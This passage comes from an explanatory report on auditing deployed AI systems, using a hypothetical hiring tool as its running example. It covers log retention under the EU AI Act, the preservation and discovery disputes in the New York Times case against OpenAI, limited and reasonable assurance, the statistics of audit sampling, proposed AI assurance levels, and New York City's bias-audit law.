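Six months is only the minimum retention period for logs. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19*, providers must keep them for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, unless other EU or national law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. Providers that are financial institutions keep their logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires. *Record keeping*, an online guide to the Act, describes a matching rule for deployers.

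Documentation must be kept for ten years and logs for six months, according to a guide to the Act by Flux Point Studios, a software vendor. Flux Point also explains that the duty to log events lasts until the system goes out of use, even if a company changes vendors or moves its database. A system in its ninth year must therefore still be able to log events, but its logs may go back only six months.

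California's four-year rule has applied since October 2025. It covers applicants' data and the outcomes of decisions, which an auditor of the job-application tool would need.

### A complaint in month eight

Suppose the AI Act's duties already apply to the job-application tool, and both companies keep logs for exactly six months. The employer rejects an applicant on 3 May, and both companies delete the log entry on 3 November. In early January, eight months after the rejection, the applicant complains of age discrimination.

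The auditor can still read the report on the 5,000 test applications, the description of release 1.0 and the monitoring plan. But the applicant's score, the text the model received and the recruiter's reason are gone. The applicant may have a copy of the CV, but the software company may no longer have a working copy of release 1.0 to run it through, because the ten-year rule covers only documents. The monthly monitoring results might help, but Annex IV requires only the plan.

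The employer could have avoided this by treating six months as a minimum. If applicants have a year to bring a claim, keeping a hiring tool's logs for only six months is hard to defend as "appropriate".

### Does privacy law forbid what auditors need?

The conflict between auditing and privacy rests on three premises:

1. Audits need detailed records.
2. Detailed records contain personal data.
3. Organisations must not keep personal data for longer than they need it.

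Each of these premises is generally true, but exceptions reduce the apparent conflict between companies' duty to delete records and auditors' need for them as evidence.

An auditor needs a detailed record to find out why a hiring tool rejected one applicant, but monthly totals are enough to show how often recruiters reversed a rejection. Version registers and settings histories contain little personal data beyond the names of the staff who approved changes, so companies can keep them for many years.

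The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) ties how long data may be kept to the purpose of keeping it. An employer that needs application logs for 12 months to answer complaints and undergo a yearly audit can justify keeping them that long. It would struggle to justify keeping every CV indefinitely in case someone wants it later. Buscemi and colleagues note that checks on record-keeping under the AI Act often rely on documents and procedures developed for the GDPR. An auditor can therefore ask for the document in which the employer justified its retention period.

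The conflict remains when nobody discovers a fault until the justified retention period has ended. If the employer learned after two years that the tool had misread Polish degrees, it could no longer find the people affected.

### Keeping less, and the evidence this loses

The draft ISO/IEC logging standard defines de-identification as removing the link between identifying attributes and the person or other entity they relate to. The employer could replace each name with a code and store the key separately, which Flux Point Studios recommends where possible. This loses little evidence, but the data remains personal because the employer can still link it to the applicant. If the employer makes the log truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies, but nobody can match a complaint to an entry. The employer may also have to remove details that explain a rejection, since a graduation year, a foreign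 degree or a long career break can help identify someone.

Keeping the full records of a random 5% of applications would give the auditor about 2,000 records a year, enough to estimate overall error rates. However, any particular applicant's record would have only a one-in-20 chance of being kept. If a fault affected 50 people, the sample would have a 92% chance of including at least one of them, but the chance falls to 40% for a fault affecting ten people.

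With layered retention, the employer could keep the full application for a year, the score, configuration and recruiter's decision for three years, and monthly totals for ten. In the second year, an auditor could see that application A-11204 scored 54 and that recruiter 7 confirmed the rejection, but could not check whether the CV listed a forklift licence. If the employer also kept a cryptographic fingerprint of the CV, the auditor could check that a copy supplied by the applicant was the same file.

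**Holds after an incident.** A hold suspends deletion of records that might concern a complaint or incident, but it can't restore records already deleted. If the software company deleted logs after 30 days, a hold at the first complaint about the diploma fault, on 2 July, would have saved every entry since the faulty release of 10 June. A hold on 14 July, when the engineer found the connection, would have been too late to save the first four days of entries, which covered about 440 applications.

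Layered retention with a hold at the first complaint would suit the hiring tool best, because most complaints arrive while the full record still exists. The random sample is also useful, because records kept only because of complaints would make the tool look worse than it is.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

A hold can also be too broad. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles to train models, and other news organisations brought similar cases. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's output logs as evidence of how often it reproduced their articles.

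In January 2025, Ona Wang, the magistrate judge supervising the exchange of evidence, refused to order OpenAI to preserve all the logs. She asked instead whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. By May, OpenAI had still not told the court whether it would preserve those chats without an order, and the news organisations had suggested that the number of deleted conversations was significant. On 13 May, Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be ..." (Wang, *Order*, 2025). The order applied even where users had requested deletion or privacy laws might require it.

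OpenAI normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. In *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the company objected that a court order to keep them broke its privacy commitments to users and rested on speculation that the plaintiffs might find something useful. The order covered most consumer accounts and business customers using OpenAI's programming interface (API), but not its Enterprise and Edu products.

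Wang soon rejected a request to reconsider the order. On 26 June, the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). Stein considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they might be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. If so, the surviving chats would underrepresent infringement, and a larger sample of them could not correct that.

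The Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which both sides agreed to, ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve new data on 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving data from accounts linked to website domains listed by the news organisations. OpenAI says that only a small, audited legal and security team can open the stored data, and that it won't currently give the data to the plaintiffs or the court.

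The final arrangement was closer to a good incident hold because it covered accounts the plaintiffs had reason to suspect rather than every user's account.

### The dispute over 20 million conversations

The news organisations also asked for 120 million older conversations and accepted 20 million as a first step. OpenAI then proposed to search this sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs. In January 2026, Stein upheld Wang's orders to produce the whole sample with identities removed, as the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. With only the search results, the plaintiffs could not have calculated a rate or checked what the search had missed.

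The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the sample runs from December 2022 to November 2024 and leaves out temporary, deleted and Enterprise chats. It therefore excludes the kind of conversation the preservation order was meant to save.

Removing identifying information caused another dispute. In a July 2026 motion, the News Plaintiffs (2026) say an AI tool made over 19 billion redactions in the first version of the sample. Wang estimated that there were more than a thousand per conversation and called the data "unusable". OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions a week later.

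The motion asks the court to punish OpenAI for its handling of the evidence. The plaintiffs allege that it:

- deleted billions of conversations after the lawsuit began, and went on deleting after the order of May 2025
- replaced over a million conversations in the sample because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error
- told the court that it could not search its logs, although it already had tools to do so.

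OpenAI replied in August that the request mischaracterised events and was based on practices that are routine in such cases, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). No ruling had been reported by early December 2026. The third allegation is a warning for auditors, who are often told that a search would be too difficult. They should ask for a demonstration, or for a list of searches the company has already run.

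The two sides now disagree about what the sample shows. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expert found 24 cases of verbatim reproduction in the 20 million conversations, or 1.2 per million. The plaintiffs say that the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched web pages. If the roughly 1.7 million replaced conversations had contained verbatim copying at ten times the average rate, the total would have been about 43 instead of 24, which is still rare. But this calculation doesn't cover the deleted and temporary chats that were never eligible for the sample, or answers that closely paraphrase an article.

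In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). These logs matter because a sample from after the filter can't show how the system behaved without it. As of 2 November, the court had not yet decided the main question, whether training on the articles was lawful "fair use" (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

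### Who holds which records

The employer in the hiring example can't satisfy an auditor alone, because three companies each hold part of the evidence.

| Company | What it usually holds | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Employer (deployer) | Applications, recruiters' decisions, complaints, its own settings | Applicants' privacy |
| Software company (provider) | Versions, changes, test results, and the tool's logs if it runs the servers | Trade secrets and other customers' data |
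| Model supplier | Model versions, billing records, and perhaps a short-lived copy of inputs and outputs | No contract with the employer or its auditor |

Contracts have to connect these records. The employer should secure four things from the software company:

- a retention period at least as long as the employer's own
- a hold on deletion within a day of a request
- a readable copy of the logs when the contract ends
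- access for the employer's auditor, including to relevant records at the model supplier.

The software company can promise the last item only if its contract with the model supplier allows it. An employer should check this before signing, because a large supplier has little reason to renegotiate after one applicant complains.

### When a customer has chosen that no data be kept

OpenAI offers some business customers "zero data retention", under which it never logs their inputs or the model's outputs. The 2025 preservation order could not apply to these inputs and outputs because OpenAI had no record of them. OpenAI normally removes other API customers' inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days.

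The software company might reasonably choose zero retention, since it leaves fewer copies of applicants' CVs. But its own log then becomes the only record of what the model received and answered, so the auditor can't check it against a supplier's copy. Billing records could still reveal missing entries, but not false ones.

A company that chooses zero retention should log each input and output itself before the supplier discards them, and send the log's latest fingerprint to someone outside the company. A company whose supplier keeps records for the usual 30 days could compare a random sample of its own log entries with the supplier's copies every month, if the supplier allows access to them.

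### Showing secrets to an auditor

The software company should not refuse an audit altogether on the grounds that its instructions to the model are a trade secret or that its logs contain other employers' data. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under controlled terms.

One proposal is to let part of an audit team read the most sensitive material on site, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. For example, an auditor might read an AI tool's full instructions at the software company's office and report only whether they mention age. Readers of the report then have to trust the auditor, because nobody else can check the finding. The company can also publish a summary and give the full report to its board and, in some cases, to regulators.

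Brundage and colleagues also propose using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share. The auditor would depend on the summaries being accurate, so it would be sensible to compare a few randomly chosen ones with the originals on site.

### Queries without copies

In a secure environment, the records stay on machines that the company controls, and the auditor sends questions to the data. For the hiring tool, this could work as follows:

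1. The company loads the complete log, and the auditor checks it against the careers website's count and an outsider's fingerprint.
2. The auditor writes a query, such as the rejection rate for each age group.
3. The query runs on the full log, including names and CVs.
4. The auditor takes away only the totals, after a check that no group is small enough to identify someone.

The check on small groups also has to take earlier answers into account. If one query counts 31 rejected applicants over 60 and another counts 30 such applicants outside the Leeds office, the difference shows that the Leeds office rejected one person over 60.

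Totals can't show whether a recruiter's reason was sensible, so the auditor also needs to read some individual files inside the environment. OpenAI provided its sample of conversations under controls meant to stop the plaintiffs from copying or printing material that wasn't directly relevant.

The copyright case also shows how such an arrangement can go wrong. OpenAI set up a "sandbox", with laptops in a room in San Francisco, so that the plaintiffs could inspect its training data. The plaintiffs reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They said that OpenAI refused to install some of their software, stopped running searches, and later erased their programs and search results from one machine. But OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says that the Times had requested a settings change that wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive. OpenAI says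 that the Times should not have been storing searches there, that no actual data was lost, and that the Times only needed to repeat the searches.

An auditor can prevent many problems by agreeing with the company beforehand on the software, on backed-up storage for queries and results, and on who may interrupt a search. The environment where the auditor searches the records should also log the queries, so that a second auditor can repeat them. The company should not see those queries before the audit ends, because they would reveal which weaknesses the auditor suspects.

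### Police records

Article 72 of the European Commission's text exempts the "sensitive operational data" of law-enforcement deployers, so the provider of a face-recognition system may never learn how many of a police force's matches were wrong. There is good reason for the exemption, since the data could reveal who is under investigation.

The exemption limits what the provider must collect, so an auditor can't count the missing data as a failure by the provider. The auditor also shouldn't treat accuracy figures from other customers as evidence about police use. The exemption does not by itself release the police from keeping their own logs. An auditor with legal authority and security clearance could examine those logs at the police force and publish only an error rate.

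## How much evidence supports an audit conclusion

An auditor who has obtained the hiring tool's logs and checked them for gaps still has to decide how strong a conclusion they support and tell readers how much work went into reaching it.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance, and the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) applies both to subjects outside finance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion, for example that recruiters reviewed a hiring tool's rejections in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor accepts a higher risk and concludes only that nothing has come to light to suggest otherwise. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the general standard for non-financial subjects, requires a limited assurance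 report to state that its assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance. According to IAASB's *ISSA 5000 FAQ* (2025), an audit of a company's accounts gives reasonable assurance and a review gives limited assurance.

The levels differ considerably in when the auditor may stop. IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Implementation Guide* (2025), written for sustainability reports, explains that in a limited engagement the auditor can finish after the planned checks if nothing looks wrong. For the hiring tool, those checks might be interviewing the head of recruitment, reviewing the monthly totals and reading 25 files. If the totals showed one recruiter confirming 900 rejections in an hour, the auditor would have to keep investigating until they could rule out or confirm a material error.

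Limited assurance can mean anything from slightly more than a token check to just short of reasonable assurance, and the IAASB sets no minimum number of procedures. Two limited assurance reports on the same tool may rest on very different amounts of work, so a reader should look at the summary of what the auditor did. Even reasonable assurance falls short of certainty, because auditors test selectively and much of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

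An auditor can give both levels of assurance in one report, as long as readers can tell which level applies to each conclusion. For the hiring tool, the auditor might give reasonable assurance that reviews took place and limited assurance that the tool treats age groups equally.

### Testing a control and testing outcomes

A control is a step meant to prevent or catch errors, such as the recruiter's review. An auditor can test whether the control operated by checking whether a recruiter reviewed each rejection. Or the auditor can test outcomes directly by having experienced recruiters reread the rejected applications and judge whether the rejections were right.

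The two tests can give different results. Suppose 299 randomly chosen rejections all show a proper review, but experienced recruiters reread the same applications and consider nine of the rejections (3%) wrong. The control operated every time but still missed errors, at a rate in line with the planted-error test, which suggested that about 900 applicants a year are wrongly rejected. Conversely, if the tool made few mistakes in a month when nobody reviewed anything, the outcomes would look fine even though applicants had no protection against a bad update.

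For reasonable assurance, ISAE 3000 requires auditors to test controls when they are relying on those controls to work, or when other procedures can't provide enough evidence alone. Other procedures often can't in hiring, where rereading rejected applications only gives another opinion about whether the applicants should have been rejected.

### One claim, from records to conclusion

Take the employer's claim that a recruiter reviewed every rejection in the tool's first year.

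1. The auditor makes the claim testable. A rejection counts as reviewed if a recruiter with permission to reverse it read the application and recorded a decision before the rejection email went out.
2. The auditor collects the tool's log, the review entries, the history of recruiters' permissions and the mail server's sending times, and compares the log with the careers website's list of applications.
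3. A program matches all 30,000 rejections with the review entries. It looks for missing reviews, recruiters without permission and emails that went out too early.
4. The auditor draws 299 rejections at random and reads the files for signs that the recruiter can't have read the application, such as a two-second review or a reason that belongs to another applicant.
5. The auditor writes a conclusion that is no stronger than these tests allow.

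The third step needs no sampling, since a computer can check every entry. Sampling is for questions that take human judgement.

Suppose the program finds nothing wrong and all 299 files are clean. The auditor still can't confirm a claim about every file, because 29,701 remain unread. A clean sample can only put an upper limit on the share of bad files.

### How many clean records are enough?

If a share *p* of all files are bad, the probability that *n* randomly chosen files are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that probability falls to 5%:

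upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean files in the sample | Upper limit on the share of bad files | Bad files possible among 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | About 3,400 |
| 59 | Just under 5% | About 1,500 |
| 299 | Just under 1% | About 300 |
| 2,995 | Just under 0.1% | About 30 |

The auditor has to read about ten times as many files to make the limit ten times as strict. The total number of files hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 299 clean files would support the same limit for an employer with 300,000 rejections.

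The auditor should decide what limit is acceptable before drawing the sample. Otherwise the employer can argue that whatever limit the sample gives is good enough, even one as high as 300 unread applications.

If one of the 299 files is bad, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%. The auditor would have needed a sample of 473 to keep the limit under 1% with one bad file. An auditor who keeps drawing more files until the result looks acceptable can no longer claim 95% confidence, so the plan should set the sample size and the permitted number of errors in advance.

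The 95% confidence level accounts only for sampling error, not for an auditor misreading a file or a log listing the wrong reviewer. It is therefore not equivalent to reasonable assurance, which the IAASB leaves to the auditor's judgement.

### What missing records do to the arithmetic

Now suppose that 4% of decisions are missing from the log, as in the reconciliation with the careers website. A sample from the log tells the auditor nothing about those decisions. In the worst case, nobody reviewed any of them:

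worst-case limit = 4% + (96% × 1%) ≈ 5%

Because the log is incomplete, the 299 clean files support no stronger a conclusion than 59 would with a complete log. A bigger sample would barely help, because the worst-case limit cannot fall below 4%.

Explaining the gap helps much more. All but 30 of the missing decisions were lost in the server outage, which probably had nothing to do with how recruiters worked. The auditor can check this against the other two servers' entries from the same weeks. If the auditor assumes the worst only about the 30 suspicious decisions, the limit is about 1.1%. The report should give both figures, since the lower one depends on an explanation that some readers may not accept.

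### Rare and severe failures

Suppose that in three of the year's 30,000 files, the tool copied an applicant's medical details into the summary that recruiters read. A random sample of 299 files has about a 3% chance of including at least one of them. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to read about 19,000 files.

Random samples can also miss clustered failures. If the review software automatically confirmed all 120 rejections from one day, a sample of 299 would have a 30% chance of missing all of them.

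Targeted selection works better for both problems. The auditor picks files where a failure is most likely or would do the most harm, such as applications that mention a disability, reviews that lasted a few seconds, decisions from the day of an update, or cases that led to complaints. Sorting the reviews by time would immediately reveal the automatic confirmations, because 120 decisions would fall in the same minute.

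A targeted sample can't show how common a failure is overall. If 12 of 150 suspicious files are bad, it doesn't follow that 8% of all files are. But if those 150 are all the files that meet the auditor's definition of suspicious, the auditor knows exactly how many of them are bad and can use a random sample to estimate an upper limit for the rest. If a random sample of 299 of the other 29,850 files contains no bad ones, the auditor can be 95% confident that the total number of bad files is at most about 310.

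Targeting requires some idea of what to look for. An auditor who never thought of medical details would not search for them. Complaints from people outside the company and some random reading are therefore useful even when the auditor has good leads.

### Four levels for AI companies

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that develop the most advanced models. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust. At the two lower levels, auditors can find mistakes but are unlikely to find fraud.

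| Level | Access and records | Can detect | Cannot detect | Cost and readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal information; written statements by the company | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that take sophisticated methods to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000; achievable |
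| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial access to models' internals; samples of training and test logs; decision records; past incidents; interviews across the company | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more; early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models; detailed logs with cryptographic proof of origin; internal messages about safety | Most concealment and corner-cutting; major training runs that the company did not disclose | Tampering with the monitoring equipment itself; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year; possibly early 2027 |
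| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs throughout; checks on hardware; unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year; possibly late 2027 |

The costs are rough guesses, and Brundage and colleagues assumed heavy investment soon when they estimated dates for the upper two levels. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They acknowledge that AAL-1 would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields.

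In an audit of the hiring tool at roughly AAL-1, the auditor would send test applications through the tool for a few weeks and mostly accept the employer's statement that recruiters review rejections. At roughly AAL-2, the auditor would check that statement against the log, repeat part of the test on 5,000 applications and interview recruiters. Neither audit would reliably expose an employer that had faked its review records from the start.

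### When does a conclusion expire?

If recruiters reviewed at least 99% of rejections between 1 March and 9 June, later events don't change that. But an employer that commissions an audit usually wants to rely on the result afterwards, and the update of 10 June may make it unsafe to do so.

Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit conclusion should lapse, or drop to a lower level, when the system changes materially. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and define what counts as a material change. Auditors would review things that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year. They would also respond to events such as releases and incidents, and monitor settings and behaviour automatically. Aviation and information security already have similar rules.

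Nobody agrees on which changes are material. In the retest, the June update changed 3% of the tool's recommendations. Auditors might disagree about whether that made it a different tool or was routine maintenance. If every small update cancelled the certificate, customers could rarely rely on it, but a loose rule would leave out-of-date certificates in force.

It helps to let each conclusion expire separately. The June update changed the model and its instructions, so an audited error rate for the tool no longer applies. The conclusion about human review could still hold, unless the update also changed what recruiters see. For each conclusion, the auditor could state in the report what would make it expire, such as any new model snapshot or a change in more than 2% of recommendations. The 2% threshold would be arbitrary, but setting it in advance would keep the company from disputing it after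 an update.

A conclusion can also go out of date without any update if live data or operating conditions change, as Owotogbe and colleagues note.

### The evidence an internal auditor would collect

Gomez and colleagues worked out what an internal audit team at a leading AI company would need for reasonable assurance. The team would report directly to the board. Their table covers five phases of a system's life and suggests a test for each kind of record, for example:

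| Phase | Record | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Unredacted board and risk committee minutes | Did any release go ahead despite unresolved safety concerns? |
| Data | Logs of what the filters removed | Did the filters catch known kinds of harmful content? |
| Development | Change logs | Did anyone make unauthorised or undocumented changes? |
| Before release | Full red-team reports | Did the fixes address root causes or only particular prompts? |
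| After release | Incident reports | Did incidents lead to model updates, stronger controls or new policies? |

Much of this requires access that Brundage and colleagues assign to AAL-2 or above. The tests are good because most look for a decision or an action rather than a policy. But only two of the table's 13 kinds of record, incident reports and security logs, come from the phase after release. An auditor of the hiring tool would have to add recruiters' reviews, applicants' complaints and error rates for different groups. The table also lists which records to ask for, but not how many of them to test.

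Gomez and colleagues expect model-level findings, such as whether a safety filter works, to go out of date fastest, followed by findings about logging and access controls, and then those about governance. They treat yearly audits as the baseline, with rapid reviews of six to eight weeks for sudden problems, though these reviews give only limited assurance.

The two papers disagree about who can provide assurance. Brundage and colleagues consider internal auditors not independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance on their own. Gomez and colleagues accept that outsiders may see an internal team as judging its own work, but they see advantages in an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. An internal audit may well be enough for the software company's board, but a rejected applicant has less reason to trust it.

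### A prototype tried on two systems

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed a procedure for outside assessors and tried it on two real systems. They use "assurance" to mean a process that is broader and more constructive than an audit and can begin before anyone builds the system.

The assessor identifies the people in six roles, from the organisation's leaders to the communities that the system affects, and interviews them about each stage of the work. After collecting data, code and documents, the assessor grades each part of the work from "lagging" to "industry-leading", with separate grades for the process and the outcome. The system as a whole then receives one of four grades:

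- inadequate access to perform the evaluation
- adequate access, but the system falls short of baseline expectations
- adequate access, and the system meets the baseline without evidence of best practice
- adequate access, and the system meets best practice.

The first grade is useful because it keeps assessors from giving a middling mark to a system they could not properly examine.

One of the two systems tagged business documents at a large private firm, and the other helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. The researchers interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second. They learned that the firm had built the tagging tool partly to show that it was doing something with AI, and a designer said "no one was asking for" it. At the housing agency, a user wanted concrete information on the system's effects but had no way to get it. Staff turnover had left gaps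 in what people knew about both projects.

Six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance also commented on the design. They mostly found it sound and easy to learn, but one could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to it.

The trials are weak evidence that the procedure works for deployed systems, because the tagging tool was already out of service and the housing system was still in testing. The researchers also collected no data, performance results or documents in the trials, so they tested the interviews much more thoroughly than the grading of outcomes. An auditor who had only interviews about the hiring tool should probably choose the first grade.

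### What to do when evidence is missing

In financial auditing, the type of opinion given under *ISA 705 (Revised), Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor's Report* depends on whether the auditor has found a material error or lacks evidence, and on how widespread the problem is. The examples below apply these rules to the claim about recruiters' reviews.

| | The problem is confined to one part | The problem is pervasive |
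|---|---|---|
| The auditor has evidence that the claim is wrong | **Qualified opinion:** one office skipped its reviews in August | **Adverse opinion:** recruiters confirmed most rejections unread |
| The auditor can't get enough evidence | **Qualified opinion:** one server's entries are missing for six weeks | **Disclaimer of opinion:** the employer deleted the whole review log |

In a qualified opinion, the auditor accepts the claim "except for" the stated problem. In a disclaimer, the auditor declines to give an opinion. A missing record doesn't always lead to either, because the auditor may find the same facts elsewhere, such as in the mail server's records.

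If the employer withholds records, the auditor first asks it to reconsider, then informs the board and looks for other evidence. If that fails and the gap could be pervasive, the auditor withdraws or disclaims an opinion. Under PCAOB's *AS 3105*, which is stricter, an auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion if the company significantly restricts the audit. The standard also bars auditors from writing "except for the limitation on our audit", because the exception must concern what the missing evidence might have revealed. For the server outage, the auditor would therefore have to refer to possible unreviewed rejections between 1 October and 12 November.

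According to PCAOB, missing evidence can justify a qualified opinion or a disclaimer even when it is missing because of the company's retention policies. The deletion may also warrant its own finding. Gomez and colleagues give a sample finding in which a company purged data under its standard retention rules before anyone could investigate an incident.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to go further and draw an adverse inference if a company refuses access without adequate justification, treating the refusal as a sign that the records are unfavourable. They cite both of these accounting standards in support, but under those standards missing evidence leads to a qualification or a disclaimer, while an adverse opinion requires evidence that the claim is wrong.

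A company's refusal to give an auditor access is stronger evidence of a problem when honest companies rarely refuse. Suppose the auditor sees a 20% chance that an employer's reviews are a sham. If 60% of employers with sham reviews would refuse access, but only 10% of honest ones would, a refusal raises the chance to 60%. If half of honest employers would also refuse, perhaps on their lawyers' advice, a refusal raises the chance only to 23%.

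The best argument for adverse inferences is that a company with sham reviews would rather have a disclaimer than an adverse opinion, so it gains by refusing to provide records. The auditor can reduce that advantage without presenting a suspicion as a finding. The report should disclaim an opinion, name the records that the company withheld, give its reasons, and explain what the refusal suggests. Customers and regulators can then treat the disclaimer as a failure.

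### Does finance-style assurance suit AI?

Accountants have long experience of how accounts go wrong and detailed rules on what correct accounts look like, but AI auditors have no equivalent of either. According to Brundage and colleagues, there are no accepted criteria detailed enough for auditing the most advanced systems, and standards take years to update while the systems change within months. Companies may also learn to satisfy the criteria without becoming safer. An auditor who applies the conventions of financial auditing to such systems could give readers unwarranted confidence.

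The objection is strong for claims about failures that nobody has seen. The sampling formula assumes that the auditor recognises a bad file on reading it and that future files will resemble past ones. Owotogbe and colleagues similarly point out that evidence of robustness to one kind of change, such as noisy images, doesn't establish robustness to another. No number of clean records could support reasonable assurance that a model will never fail in a new and dangerous way.

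Auditors can test many of the claims that matter once a system is in use without a theory of how the model fails. Checking that a recruiter reviewed each rejection is much like checking that a manager approved each invoice. Auditors can similarly check which version was running, whether an alert led to a decision, and whether the company reported an incident on time.

An auditor can give reasonable assurance on claims about records and controls and limited assurance on error rates where the criteria are clear, but cannot give an opinion on unknown dangers. Brundage and colleagues propose keeping loosely structured red-teaming alongside the standard procedures to look for such dangers. They also propose keeping the general goals of an audit fixed while letting its methods change with the technology.

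Even in finance, audit methods have sometimes failed badly. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to check auditors' work.

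## What audits of deployed AI have required and found

Auditors of AI systems have only a few years of practice to learn from. Some have had a legal right to data from real use, while others have relied on what a company chose to show them.

### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers software that scores or sorts people for hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool in advance.

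The audit consists mostly of arithmetic. For each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, the auditor works out what share of candidates the tool selects, then compares it with the share for the most successful group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate of any group

If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no pass mark, but a common rule of thumb in US discrimination cases is that a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

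The city's rules require historical data, meaning data from employers' real use of the tool. Several employers may pool their data, but an employer that already uses the tool can rely on a pooled audit only if it contributed its own data. The auditor may use test data only when there is too little historical data for a statistically significant result. The published summary must then explain why test data was used and describe where it came from.

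If no other employer had used the job-application tool, an audit before its launch on 1 March would have to use test data. A year later, the employer would have 40,000 real applications on file and could no longer cite a lack of real data as a reason to use test data.

Even with real data, auditors can miss a fault if they pool the whole year's results. Suppose half the applicants are women, and the 10 June update made the tool less favourable to them.

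| Period | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1,375 of 5,500 (25%) | 1,375 of 5,500 (25%) | 1.00 |
| After the update | 4,060 of 14,500 (28%) | 3,190 of 14,500 (22%) | 0.79 |
| Whole year | 5,435 of 20,000 (27.2%) | 4,565 of 20,000 (22.8%) | 0.84 |

The published figure would be 0.84, above the usual warning level, but the version in use scores 0.79. The rules don't require separate figures for each version. To calculate them, the auditor needs the deployment record as well as the list of applicants.

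The ratios may leave out some applicants. If 15,000 of this employer's 40,000 applicants don't state their race, the racial comparison covers only the other 25,000, though the summary has to give the number left out. The auditor may also exclude a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which here means fewer than 800 people.

The audit doesn't cover age or disability. It also doesn't test whether the tool picks good candidates, so a tool that selected people at random would get excellent impact ratios.

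### Few employers published an audit

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers (under 5%) and notices to candidates from 13.

The other employers may not have broken the law, because the city's rules apply only if an employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this test, and outsiders can't tell whether an employer is breaking the law or has no tool covered by it.

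In the hiring example, recruiters confirm 98% of the tool's rejections and catch only about 40% of planted errors, which suggests that they give its output a lot of weight. The employer could argue that the law doesn't apply because its recruiters make the decisions, but these records of human review cast doubt on that. An investigator who looked only at the employer's website would not see them.

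Nearly all the published audits in Wright and colleagues' study reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may really produce such even results, but employers with bad results also have a reason to decide that the law doesn't cover their tools, so the published audits are a poor guide to hiring tools in general. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed people working under the law and found that auditors also struggled to get data from employers and tool developers.

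New York's State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and had received two. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, 75% of the calls did not reach the department properly. The department had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

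Both teams examined the same companies, so most of the difference must come from their methods. The fact that there were only two complaints is even weaker evidence of compliance, since rejected candidates seldom know that a tool was involved, and any who tried to complain may not have reached the right office.

### Large platforms in the European Union

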